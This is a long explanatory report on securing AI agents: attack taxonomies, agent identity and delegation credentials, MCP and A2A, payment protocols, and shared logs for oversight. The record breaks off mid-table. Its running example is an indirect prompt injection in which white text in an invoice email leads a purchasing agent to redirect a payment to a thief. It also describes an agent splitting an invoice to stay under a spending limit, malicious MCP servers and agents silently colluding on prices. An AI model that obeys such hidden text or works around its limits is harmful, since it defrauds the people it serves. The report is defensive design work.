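The draft SP 2400-102, by Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The hidden-email attack targets a generative model that is already in use. The attacker wants to make the system serve a purpose its owner did not intend, and needs only the ability to send an email and very little knowledge of the model. NIST already called this class indirect prompt injection in its 2025 edition, to distinguish it from attacks in which the user types the hostile instruction.

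NIST intends the draft to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. The new index of attacks on agents is meant to make precise references easier. An overlay could use it to name the attack that each control reduces. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

The guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, NSA and other agencies in April 2026 sorts risks into five categories. *Privilege* risks come from giving an agent too much access, and *design and configuration* risks come from a poor setup. *Behaviour* risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in ways nobody intended. *Structural* risks come from connections that can spread a failure between agents, tools and other systems. *Accountability* risks arise when nobody can reconstruct who or what made a decision.

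OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. All ten entries could apply to the purchasing agent.

| OWASP entry | Example in the purchasing company |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | White letters in an email give the agent a new aim |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent makes forty small payments, each within its limit |
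| Identity and privilege abuse | A sub-agent works under the manager's login |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A catalogue connector from an outside developer contains hostile code |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script attached to a quote |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false account number stored on Monday affects Friday's payment |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone alters messages between the buyer's and supplier's agents |
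| Cascading failures | One wrong price spreads into every later order |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive summary leads an employee to approve a false invoice |
| Rogue agents | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it |

*AI Agent Attack Surface Map and Security Checklist* (Ganglani, 2026) makes the OWASP list more practical for developers by matching it to eight places where an attacker can reach an agent.

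All three documents cover hostile instructions in material an agent reads. The joint guide and the OWASP list also treat excessive access as a separate risk, which supports starting with permissions.

A taxonomy of attacks has no natural place for an agent that pays an invoice twice by mistake, because there is no attacker. The joint guide has a category for this, but its categories are broad and overlap. The theft from the purchasing company involves excessive privilege, a poor design and a log that points to a trusted agent, so a manager who counted risks by category could count it three times. The OWASP list is more specific but mixes causes with consequences. For example, it includes both poisoned memory and the cascading failures that poisoned memory can cause.

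None of the three documents clearly covers bad deals. If the supplier's agent persuades the purchasing agent to accept a price 15% too high, there may be no attack, fault or breach of permissions. The documents also leave each company to estimate how often its own agent would suffer each problem.

### Authentication: establishing which agent is acting

A system has to identify who or what is making a request before it can enforce permissions. *Authentication* means checking that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. *Authorisation* means deciding what that person or program may do.

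Many companies give an agent an employee's login instead of its own. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes how this can hide an attack. If an attacker hijacks the agent and has it export a customer list at two in the morning, the security log shows a legitimate export by the employee, with no sign that a machine did it.

Another shortcut is to reuse a *service account*, a shared login for software. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a procurement assistant that inherits a service account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, and with no attacker involved, it breaches purchasing policy, renews contracts at outdated prices and changes suppliers' bank details during a data "fix". The finance system approves the bank changes automatically. Bradshaw blames flat permissions, long-lived credentials and the lack of a named sponsor, among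 other things.

In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo treat these as old mistakes that agents make more dangerous. They recommend that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system operating it. The purchasing company's payment log would then name the agent and the manager it works for.

They also warn about API keys and *bearer tokens*. Anyone who has a bearer token can use it, and developers often leave these tokens in logs and configuration files, where a thief can copy them.

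A technique called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a copied token much less useful. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The identity server, which issues the company's credentials, puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the agent signs a short statement with the private key, and the receiving system checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who finds only the token in a log cannot produce the signature.

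The agent also needs a reliable way to get its first credential. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, can provide one. Its companion software checks which program is running and where, then issues a short-lived cryptographic identity, so nobody has to store a password in a file. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

### NIST's project on agent identity

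NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with commercial products, began work on agent identity in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose applying existing standards to agents and ask for public comment on how to do so. Their questions include what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should be permanent or last for only one task, and how an agent can prove it is authorized to take a particular action.

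Booth and colleagues propose starting with agents inside companies, where the owner can see and control more, and leaving external agents from untrusted sources for later. The project would therefore help the company identify its own purchasing agent but not, at first, the supplier's agent negotiating with it.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE has published a summary of them and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It plans to produce a final practice guide based on systems built in its laboratory. In August, Fisher and Galluzzo began a series that was to move from bad habits to design principles. Booth and three co-authors continued it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

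Another part of NIST asked for comments on the security of agents. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarised the filings and found support for unique credentials, narrow authorisation and revocation at machine speed. Respondents also agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several respondents, including Okta and GoDaddy, sell identity services or propose their own naming systems, so their support for agent identities is partly commercial.

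In a response to NIST, a group of members of the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, argued that people and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing, and that the systems organisations have installed fall short of those expectations. There is plenty of written advice, including the Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), but the purchasing company can use little of it if its accounting software recognises only the roles "admin" and "user".

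### Authorisation: narrowing what the agent may do

Recognising the purchasing agent at login does not determine what it is allowed to do. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege in advance when an agent's actions are hard to predict.

One workable approach is to grant an agent authority for each task as it arises. A purchasing agent, for example, starts with permission to read its mailbox and little else. When an invoice arrives, the agent requests permission to pay it, and a separate program applies the company's rules to approve or refuse the request. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN specification standardises how other software sends such requests to a decision program. The purchasing team could then change a rule in one place without rebuilding the agent.

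Ordinary OAuth permissions, called scopes, are often too coarse. A scope might allow payments without limiting the amount or the recipient. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a program request more precise permissions. In one example from its specification, a program requests permission to make a single payment, specifying the amount and the recipient's name and bank account.

Data, like permissions, can become sensitive when combined. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle this when an agent gathers data from several sources. An employee might be allowed to see one supplier's quote, but an agent that has read every supplier's quote could reveal the company's whole negotiating position in one summary.

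Narrow permissions do not fully contain an agent either. NIST's August post warns that a strictly limited agent may gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten credential. If someone saved the finance director's password in a shared folder that the agent can read, the agent could use it to reach systems outside its own permissions. The company therefore has to clean up old credentials and run the agent in a confined environment, as well as write good rules.

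Asking a person to approve each request for more access brings back the problem of approvers who don't pay attention. NIST's post compares this with attacks in which criminals send a victim login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. It mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy, where a person reviews the agent's planned actions all at once and the agent then works within the plan. This suits routine work such as processing invoices better than a negotiation, which may change direction after every message.

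### A delegation chain from manager to payment

A company that gives each agent its own identity also needs to record who authorised the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token states what the user has authorised the agent to do. The paper also proposes translating plain-language instructions into formal access rules that a person can inspect. Inspection is important because the translation can go wrong. For example, "Handle the usual suppliers" could become a list of 12 companies or of 1,200.

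An older specification, OAuth token exchange (2020), already supports part of this idea. As Darinor explains, it puts two identities in one token. The *sub* field names the person who delegated the authority, and the *act* field names whoever is acting for that person. The log can then record that the agent paid an invoice on the manager's behalf.

Suppose the purchasing manager authorises the purchasing agent, which starts a payment sub-agent to pay one invoice for $990. The company's identity server issues all three credentials.

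| Field | Manager's login | Purchasing agent's credential | Payment sub-agent's credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Identity server | Identity server, on the manager's authority | Identity server, at the purchasing agent's request |
| Holder | Purchasing manager | Purchasing agent | Payment sub-agent |
| Purpose | Manage purchasing | Read the mailbox, edit supplier records, pay invoices | Pay invoice 1047 from supplier 88 |
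| Limit | $50,000 per order | $5,000 per invoice | $990, once |
| Expiry | 8 hours | 1 hour, renewable for 30 days | 10 minutes |

Authority shrinks at each step. The sub-agent cannot read email, pay a different invoice or pay the same one twice. The identity server enforces this by refusing any request for the third credential that exceeds what the second allows.

The purchasing agent also works at night, so its authority can outlast the manager's login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, includes this *durable delegated authority* among its use cases. It also covers agents that act for several users. If two managers with different spending limits share the purchasing agent, each credential should name the manager whose request it serves. Otherwise, the junior manager could spend under the senior manager's limit.

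Longer chains expose a weakness in the token exchange specification. A token can list earlier participants by nesting one *act* field inside another, so the sub-agent's token can also name the purchasing agent. But the specification requires receiving systems to base access decisions only on the main fields and the current actor, treating earlier participants as information only. The payment system can log that the purchasing agent took part, but it should not refuse a payment for that reason.

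Companies often lose even this information. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a commentary from the authorisation company Permit.io, describes an agent that calls a second agent, which calls a service. The service often receives only the second agent's credential, without the original user's intent or restrictions. A draft standard called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry that context along the chain. The protocols between agents set the rules for the messages themselves.

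### Which check stops the changed payee

The email arrives, and the model follows the instruction written in white letters. The purchasing agent changes supplier 88's bank account, which its credential permits. It then requests a credential to pay invoice 1047, starts the sub-agent and gives it the task. The sub-agent instructs the payment system to pay the invoice, and the system looks up the supplier's bank account, which is now the thief's.

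| Check | What it establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The company's server issued the credential | Passes |
| Proof of possession | The sub-agent holds the matching private key | Passes |
| Expiry | The ten minutes have not run out | Passes |
| Amount | The payment is no more than $990 | Passes |
| Delegation record | The authority comes from the manager through the purchasing agent | Passes |
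| Supplier number | The payment is for supplier 88 | Passes |
| Account number | The account matches the one an employee last confirmed | Fails, and the payment stops |

The last check works only if the agent cannot change the confirmed account number. Suppose the company uses Rich Authorization Requests to include the bank account in the payment credential, but the identity server copies the account number from the supplier record, which the agent has just edited. The server would issue a valid credential naming the thief's account, and the payment system would find a match. The server should instead take the number from a separate list that changes only after an employee telephones the supplier.

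The company could also stop the attack earlier by removing the "edit supplier records" permission from the purchasing agent's credential, or by limiting that permission to delivery dates and contact names. The database would then reject the new account number before any payment began. This takes less work than checking every payment, but someone has to make the genuine changes by hand. The separate list would still be a useful second barrier, since a thief might reach the supplier record through another program.

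### Why a valid credential cannot make an instruction legitimate

Each credential in the example is genuine, and the system that issued it worked correctly. The credentials establish who is making the request and what they are allowed to do, but contain no information about why the model made it.

The model reads the manager's instructions and the thief's white text as one text, and the surrounding software attaches the purchasing agent's credential to any request that results. The credential is the same whichever part of the text led to the request. A stronger signature would more reliably confirm what the company already knows, that the request came from the agent.

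A commenter on NIST's August post objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. The objection is correct, though narrow permissions still limit what an attacker can do after taking over the model. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, presented NIST with a similar argument. It compared prompt injection to attempts to fool face recognition, where designers expect hostile inputs and build several layers of protection.

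Another response is to track where information comes from, so that a system can consider an input's source before allowing an action. Booth and colleagues list this as a possible subject of their project. The company could label everything from an outside email as untrusted and block any account change based on it.

That rule would stop the white letters, but suppliers also announce new bank accounts by email, so the company would block all 40 genuine changes a month along with the false one. It could require an email with a verified sender, but a thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can send one. The company can therefore use source tracking to decide when to make the telephone call, but not as a substitute for it.

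### Short-lived credentials and revocation

Credentials need to expire as well as have limited permissions. If a developer leaves a 90-day key in a log and a thief finds it at a random time during those 90 days, it will work for another 45 days on average. A ten-minute token found the same way would work for about another five minutes. Quick expiry limits the damage from theft but doesn't protect against hidden instructions, because a hijacked agent can obtain a new token.

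Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. It is difficult because many systems check a token's signature and expiry without contacting the issuer. This check is fast, but it still accepts a cancelled token until the token expires.

Suppose the identity server issues the sub-agent a credential at 10:00 that expires at 10:10, and the engineer on call cancels it at 10:03. A payment system that checks only the signature and expiry will accept the credential until 10:10. If the payment system also checks with the identity server before every payment, the cancellation takes effect at the next request. For 2,000 payments a month, the extra work is trivial. Payments would stop whenever the identity server was down, but delayed payments are usually easier to fix than theft.

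The server can also help cut off sub-agents that keep working after the main agent stops. If it records which credential each new one was derived from, it can cancel the purchasing agent's credential and all credentials derived from it in one operation. This works only for credentials that the server issued. If an employee pasted a supplier's API key into the sub-agent's settings, the server has no record of the key. Cancelling credentials that another company has issued or accepted is harder still.

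Staff changes can create the same problem less visibly. When the purchasing manager leaves, the company closes the manager's login, but the agent's authority can still be renewed for up to 30 days. The server should end that authority or prompt a new sponsor to accept it. SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, can pass the change to the company's other software.

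### Existing standards or a new identity system

Researchers disagree about how far existing standards can meet these needs. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that OAuth, OpenID Connect and SAML, an older standard for logging in across organisations, remain useful for single agents but fall well short for groups of autonomous ones. It proposes a new system in which agents carry verifiable credentials that do not depend on one central authority. NIST's engineers accept that current standards will need to evolve, but argue that their essential features are available now.

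Within one company, the purchasing example mostly supports NIST. A single identity server can issue, narrow and cancel every credential with existing technology, and the weaknesses come mainly from carelessly set permissions. The case for something new is stronger when the purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent, because neither company has reason to trust the other's server.

### Agent IDs and the privacy of the people behind them

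*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, and linking it to information that parties unfamiliar with the system can look up. A supplier could check whether a purchasing agent has a safety certification, an investigator could learn whom to question after an incident, and anyone affected could find out whom to contact to shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues consider IDs most warranted where a system can have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions.

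Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries about the privacy of people who use agents, for example to look for a new job, manage an illness or find affordable housing. If an agent presents the same identifier everywhere, different services can combine their records about its user. Websites already track people in this way, but an agent's requests can reveal more. A visit to an airline's site shows an interest in flying, while a request to an agent might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveller wants to hide from an employer.

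Companies have a similar but smaller concern. If a company's purchasing agent uses one permanent ID, suppliers who share information can see how many of their competitors it has approached, and the company may lose some bargaining power.

Flanagan's answer is to ask what each party needs to know. A service can check that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it. A hotel needs to know that the agent can pay for a room, and perhaps that someone will cover any damage, but not why the traveller is making the trip. Flanagan also notes that a piece of software and one running copy of it have different identities, and that discussions of OAuth have often blurred the two.

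Several technical measures can limit what services learn about a user. OpenID Connect already lets an identity server give each service a different identifier for the same user, so that two services cannot match their records by identifier alone. An agent system could do the same. Other methods let the holder of a credential prove a single fact, such as a spending limit above $990, without revealing the rest of the credential.

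These measures reduce the problem but do not remove it. Two hotels that receive different identifiers may still match a traveller by payment card or unusual dates. The issuer may also keep a record that links the identifiers to the person, since an investigator would need that link after a fraud. That record would be valuable to thieves and governments, and the issuer would have to decide how long to keep it and who could open it.

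A permanent public ID for every agent seems hard to justify, but anonymity is poorly suited to an agent that can send out $10 million a month. A company using such an agent for purchasing could give each supplier a different identifier for it. The company could keep the record linking those identifiers to the manager on its own server and open it when a payment is disputed. A person using an agent to seek medical advice needs stronger privacy protection, and in many cases the service doesn't need to identify the agent at all.

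## The protocols agents use to reach tools and each other

The purchasing agent presents its credentials in messages to other software, and both sides have to agree on the format. A *protocol* is a set of rules for such messages. Without a shared protocol, a company with five agents and 20 tools could need 100 connectors, one for each pairing. With one, it needs 25, one for each agent and one for each tool.

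The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. The purchasing company could use MCP to reach its own payment system and A2A to deal with a supplier's agent.

### How an agent calls a tool

MCP connects a client, part of the software around the model, to a server that offers tools. The purchasing company might run one server for its mailbox, one for its supplier database and one for payments. The current version, 2026-07-28, is named after its release date. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth release and reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the developer kits. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of agents using MCP is much smaller.

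*Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes the exchange between client and server. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The payment server might offer a tool called "pay_invoice", which needs an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends the call, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

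A server that requires a login refuses a call without a token. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the refusal directs the client to the identity server that issues the tokens. The user approves the request in a browser, and the client receives a token valid only for the original server and repeats the call. If the token covers reading invoices but not paying them, the server should name the missing permission, and the client can request it.

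This chapter builds on ten OAuth and OpenID specifications. They do not include token exchange, which would record the manager behind the agent; Rich Authorization Requests, which would limit a payment to $990; or proof of possession, which would make a stolen token useless. A client and server may agree to add these techniques, but software from another maker might not support them.

Errors come in two kinds. A *protocol error* means the request was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist. A *tool execution error* means the server understood the request but the tool could not complete it. Clients should pass execution errors to the model so it can correct itself and try again.

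Retrying helps when the model gets a date wrong, but it could defeat a spending limit. If the payment server replies that payments above $1,000 need approval, the model might split an invoice for $3,960 into four payments of $990, even if no one is trying to steal money. A limit on the total paid for each invoice would prevent this.

### How one agent gives work to another

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes four objects that the protocol standardises. For example, a supplier's agent publishes an *agent card* at a fixed address on the supplier's website, listing the agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and the ways to log in. A purchasing agent reads the card and sends a *message*. The supplier's agent can answer directly or open a *task* with its own number and progress updates. The task's output, such as a quote, is an *artifact*.

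A task can pause to wait for more information or a login. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and any message sent to it after that produces an error.

A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The purchasing company sees the agent card, the messages and the state of the task, but not the supplier's model, tools or plans. Suppliers would be unlikely to agree to more disclosure, because a buyer who could read the plans might learn the lowest price the supplier would accept.

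*What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* describes a way to verify a digital signature on an agent card. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. The agent may still lack the skills its card advertises.

### From the request for a quote to the payment

Suppose the company needs 90 air filters. The purchasing agent asks supplier 88's agent for a quote and accepts a price of $11 each, or $990 in total. The supplier emails invoice 1047, and the payment sub-agent pays it.

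| Message | Protocol | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | A2A | The supplier's agent, its skills, addresses and login methods |
| Request for a quote | A2A | Message number, protocol version, "90 air filters", the buyer's credential |
| Task opened | A2A | Task number, conversation number, state "working" |
| Question about delivery | A2A | Same task number, state "input required", the question |
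| Answer | A2A | New message number, same task number, the delivery address |
| Quote | A2A | Same task number, the price of $990, state "completed" |
| Order | A2A | New task number, same conversation number, acceptance of the quote |
| Tool list | MCP | Names, descriptions and inputs of the payment server's tools |
| Payment call | MCP | Request number, protocol version, the client's technical capabilities, "pay_invoice", invoice 1047, supplier 88, $990, the sub-agent's credential |
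| Payment result | MCP | Same request number, and a payment reference or an error |

The order needs a new task because the quote completed the old one. The conversation number links the two tasks, but neither protocol links them to the payment. An investigator would have to match the price and supplier by hand, unless the company had put its own order number in every message. If the purchasing agent starts the payment sub-agent inside the company's own software, neither protocol records that handover.

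The invoice email could contain an instruction hidden in white text. The agent reads its mailbox through MCP, so the instruction reaches the model inside a correctly formatted tool result. The model then calls a tool that changes the bank account listed for supplier 88. The later payment call has the same invoice number, supplier number and amount as it would in an honest purchase. Only the earlier call contains the thief's account number, and it has no field to record that an email prompted the change.

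### What the specifications leave optional or omit

The MCP specification uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations that a developer may set aside for good reason, and "may" for options. Most of the information an investigator would want about the payment is optional or has no field.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a client should give its name and version with each request. This name refers to the software, and the protocol does not verify it. A token can identify the person behind the agent, but only if the identity server puts that person's name in it. When the client and server run on the same computer, the client normally takes its credentials from local settings, and these may be a key that several people share.

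MCP has no standard field for the reason behind a call. An A2A message can explain a request in plain language, but the sender can omit the explanation or give a false one. TinyFish, a company that publishes commentary on agents, points out the same gap in an MCP tool result: "It carries nothing about whether the action had authority to happen."

MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but doesn't require it. The current version gives servers a better way to ask for approval. A payment server, for example, can hold a call and request confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The record contains the word "accept", but no proof that a person gave the answer or which person it was.

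*The chain of sub-agents.* MCP messages may carry a trace number in a W3C format. If every sub-agent copies the number, an investigator can collect all the messages from one job, but the number does not show who gave authority to whom. The trace number matters more now that MCP has removed the session number, which some companies may have used to group an agent's calls (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A2A hides any sub-agents on the supplier's side by design.

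A client can send a signal to cancel a single MCP request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the server should then stop work, but it may ignore the signal if the work is finished or can't be cancelled, as is often true of a bank transfer. A2A has a similar command for cancelling a single task. Neither protocol has a standard message that stops an agent and everything it has started, so a company that needs to do this still has to revoke credentials at its identity server.

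One reason to leave these fields out is that a compulsory name and purpose would send personal details to every tool an agent uses, even a weather service that does not need to know who wants the forecast. This reason is much weaker for payments. MCP lets companies add private fields, so the purchasing company could attach an approval number to each payment call and have its own payment server refuse calls without one, although a supplier's software could not interpret the number.

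### What security researchers found in MCP

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) collects early security findings. It cites research by the security company Knostic, which found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication. This count doesn't show what share of MCP servers lack authentication. Some of the servers may have offered only public information, but any that handled payments would have been open to anyone who found them.

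The paper also lists four incidents:

- A bug in the MCP server of Asana, a maker of project-management software, exposed data across different customers' accounts.
- A package called mcp-remote, with more than 437,000 downloads, allowed a malicious server to run its own code on the user's computer.
- An unofficial server for the email service Postmark secretly copied every message it sent to an attacker.
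- Hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak sensitive data.

The Copilot case is an example of prompt injection in general, not of a fault in MCP, and the download count for mcp-remote does not measure the number of victims. All three authors work for companies that sell security, compliance or MCP products, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but the incidents are specific enough to check.

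Users can easily mistake a dangerous server for an official one. Errico and colleagues found two unofficial packages with names that suggested they came from Slack, which had no official MCP server at the time. Developers had to prove they owned a code repository or web domain to list a server in the MCP registry, but nobody reviewed the code. A developer can also publish a harmless server, wait for companies to adopt it and then change what it does. A company could guard against this by approving one fixed version of each server and comparing its tool list with the approved copy every day.

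Connections that are harmless on their own can also be risky in combination. The paper calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, reads material from strangers and can send information out. The purchasing agent does all three, since it holds competitors' quotes, reads suppliers' emails and replies to them. An instruction hidden in an email could therefore make it reveal one supplier's price to another, even if it had no access to the payment system.

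### What later versions fixed

The earliest versions of MCP had no authentication mechanism, and the maintainers added OAuth in March 2025. Errico and colleagues studied the June 2025 version. Several changes in the current version close gaps between identity servers.

Suppose the purchasing agent connects to its own payment server and to an outside catalogue, each with a separate identity server. A malicious identity server at the catalogue could try to get the client to send it a login code issued by the company's server. If a reply includes its issuer's name, the client must now check it against the name it expected and reject the reply if they differ. Some identity servers still omit the name, in which case the client may proceed. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version. Clients also must not reuse one identity server's credentials with another.

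Model Context Protocol (2026) also announces that web requests must now carry the tool's name in a header, a label outside the main message. A gateway between the agent and its servers can read the label and block every call to the tool that edits bank details. The company can then enforce the rule in one place, whichever model it uses.

Authorisation remains optional in the current specification. The chapter on tools requires servers to "implement proper access controls", but testers could disagree about what counts as "proper". Some of the 1,800 open servers might well comply with the specification. The new checks would not have stopped the false Postmark server either, because its users had given it their email willingly.

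### Payment protocols for agents

Several companies have designed protocols for payments, and some of these do record approval. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to work alongside A2A and MCP. It uses *mandates*, statements that a user signs with a cryptographic key. If the user is present, the seller signs a list of the goods and their price, and the user signs it too. If the user is away, the agent works under limits the user signed beforehand.

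A signature on an exact purchase would help the purchasing company. If the supplier's signed document also named its bank account, and the company had the supplier's genuine key, the payment system could detect the thief's account number. A mandate signed in advance for "invoices up to $5,000" would help much less, because it would cover the fraudulent payment.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. It covers checkout in online shops, where the agent gives the seller a payment token with a maximum amount. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase had introduced x402 that May for small automatic purchases, such as access to one page of data. The seller's server replies to a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. No person has to approve the payment, so any spending limit has to be in the agent's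 wallet. Most of this work concerns shopping or small online purchases, while the invented company pays invoices by bank transfer.

### Who maintains the protocols

MCP and A2A now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded in December 2025. OpenAI describes its purpose as "neutral stewardship" of open infrastructure for agents. Anthropic contributed MCP, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving agents instructions about a software project. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A that August, and A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026.

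According to *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025), founding platinum membership costs $350,000. The eight founding platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several of them compete with each other, which makes it harder for one to shape a protocol to favor its own products. But a company that only uses agents, like the purchasing company, has no comparable place among them.

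The Agentic AI Foundation has working groups on security and on multi-step business processes, including handovers between agents. The second group could address the missing record of delegation. MCP's maintainers now give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, so companies have time to adapt their controls.

Much of what these protocols build on comes from formal standards bodies. MCP's authorisation rules rely on OAuth documents from the IETF. MCP cites two of these, including OAuth 2.1, as drafts. Transaction Tokens, the draft standard for delegation chains, also comes from the IETF. At W3C, one community group works on protocols between agents and another on WebMCP, a proposal that would let web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. Anyone can join these groups, but their reports are not W3C standards.

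### The December 2026 consortium

On 7 December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the workplace software company Notion published an open letter under the name Interoperable Context (2026). They want customers to be able to move their "context" from one agent to another. Context here means the material that makes an agent useful to a particular person or business, such as documents, instructions and working habits.

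The four companies promise to expand their support for existing standards, extend those standards where necessary and develop new ones together where none exist. They set no deadlines and no test of whether a member has kept its promise. They accept that conversation histories, memories and personal settings may stay inside one agent or platform, partly for privacy. A customer could therefore move its documents but lose much of what an agent had learned about it. Other developers can make their products more compatible through APIs without joining, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达、OpenAI、微软联手组建联盟，打破AI智能体之间的数据壁垒* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg.

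The consortium published no specification of its own with the letter. It names MCP, AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and Agent Plugins as foundations, but not A2A. Anthropic and Google, which created the two main protocols, are not among the four companies.

Agent Plugins has a published specification, version 1.0.0, and a steering committee with members from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. It defines a folder that holds an agent's reusable instructions, called skills, and the settings for its MCP servers. The purchasing company could put its invoice procedure in such a folder and load it into another maker's agent, but it would have to set up the ban on editing bank details again because the shared format doesn't include permissions. Any malicious server listed in the folder would also carry over to the new agent.

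## What interoperability requirements would add to oversight

Proposals for agent interoperability often don't distinguish between two meanings of the term. *Working interoperability* lets agents from different makers do a job together. *Oversight interoperability* lets a supervisor identify, monitor and stop agents from different makers without a separate method for each maker.

MCP and A2A mainly provide working interoperability. They let the purchasing agent order 90 air filters from a supplier's agent it has never dealt with, but neither protocol requires a record of who authorised the order. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares five agent protocols with six features of governance and finds that none sets out when an agent must refer a decision to a person. MCP and ERC-8004, a proposed registry of agents on the Ethereum blockchain,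 earned partial credit for audit, and no protocol earned full credit. A2A's optional Traceability extension adds numbers that link related messages, but it does not define a log that would reveal tampering. A purchasing company needs escalation and audit, but it can do without some of the six features, such as voting, that are meant for groups of agents making decisions together.

Oversight interoperability doesn't require agents to connect. Agents that cannot exchange messages can still keep logs in the same format, and a regulator could require that format without making competitors open their products to each other. Several of the dangers described below come from connecting agents, so a requirement limited to records would avoid them.

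### One monitor for many agents

Suppose the purchasing company adds agents from four other makers, for travel, recruitment, customer service and accounts. One maker's log records a change of bank details as "vendor_update", and another's as "record edit, type 4". If the company wants an alarm whenever an agent changes bank details after reading outside email, an engineer has to write and maintain a separate rule for each of the five agents. With a common log format, one rule covers all five and any the company adds later.

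An interoperability standard needs to cover only a shared list of action names (such as read, change, pay and delegate), an identifier for the agent, the object it acted on, the time and the result. The models and tools can differ.

A monitor that covers several companies could find fraud that a single company might miss. If the thief sent the white-letter email to 30 companies, naming a different supplier each time but always the same new account number, each company would see one fraudulent change among about 40 genuine ones that month. Someone comparing all 1,230 changes would see the same account number 30 times.

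In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the lack of this wider view a population-scale monitoring gap. In one of their examples, sellers' agents in an online marketplace each learn that rivals match every price cut, and they settle on high prices without exchanging a message. A search of their communications would find nothing, but the marketplace operator can see the prices rise together. The report cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%. That software was much simpler than today's agents, so the figure shows that silent coordination is possible but doesn't indicate how often agents would do it.

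### Tracing an action across companies

When agents from two companies deal with each other, each company logs its own side, and often nobody can join the logs. Reid and colleagues propose three remedies: identities that any counterparty can check, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature by each company on its own records. Tracing also requires, at a minimum, a job number that passes from one company to the next and a reference from each record to the ones before it.

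To see what these fields add, suppose the purchasing company had no check on changed accounts and paid invoice 1047, for $990, to the thief. A month later, supplier 88 complains that it never received the money. In this version, the white letters came from the supplier's own agent. The thief had altered a notice on a delivery firm's website, and the agent copied the notice, including the hidden instruction, into its emails to 61 customers.

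The two companies first try to reconstruct the theft from the logs they happen to have.

| Question | Purchasing company's record | Supplier's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sale was it? | Invoice 1047, $990 | Invoice 1047, $990 | Match |
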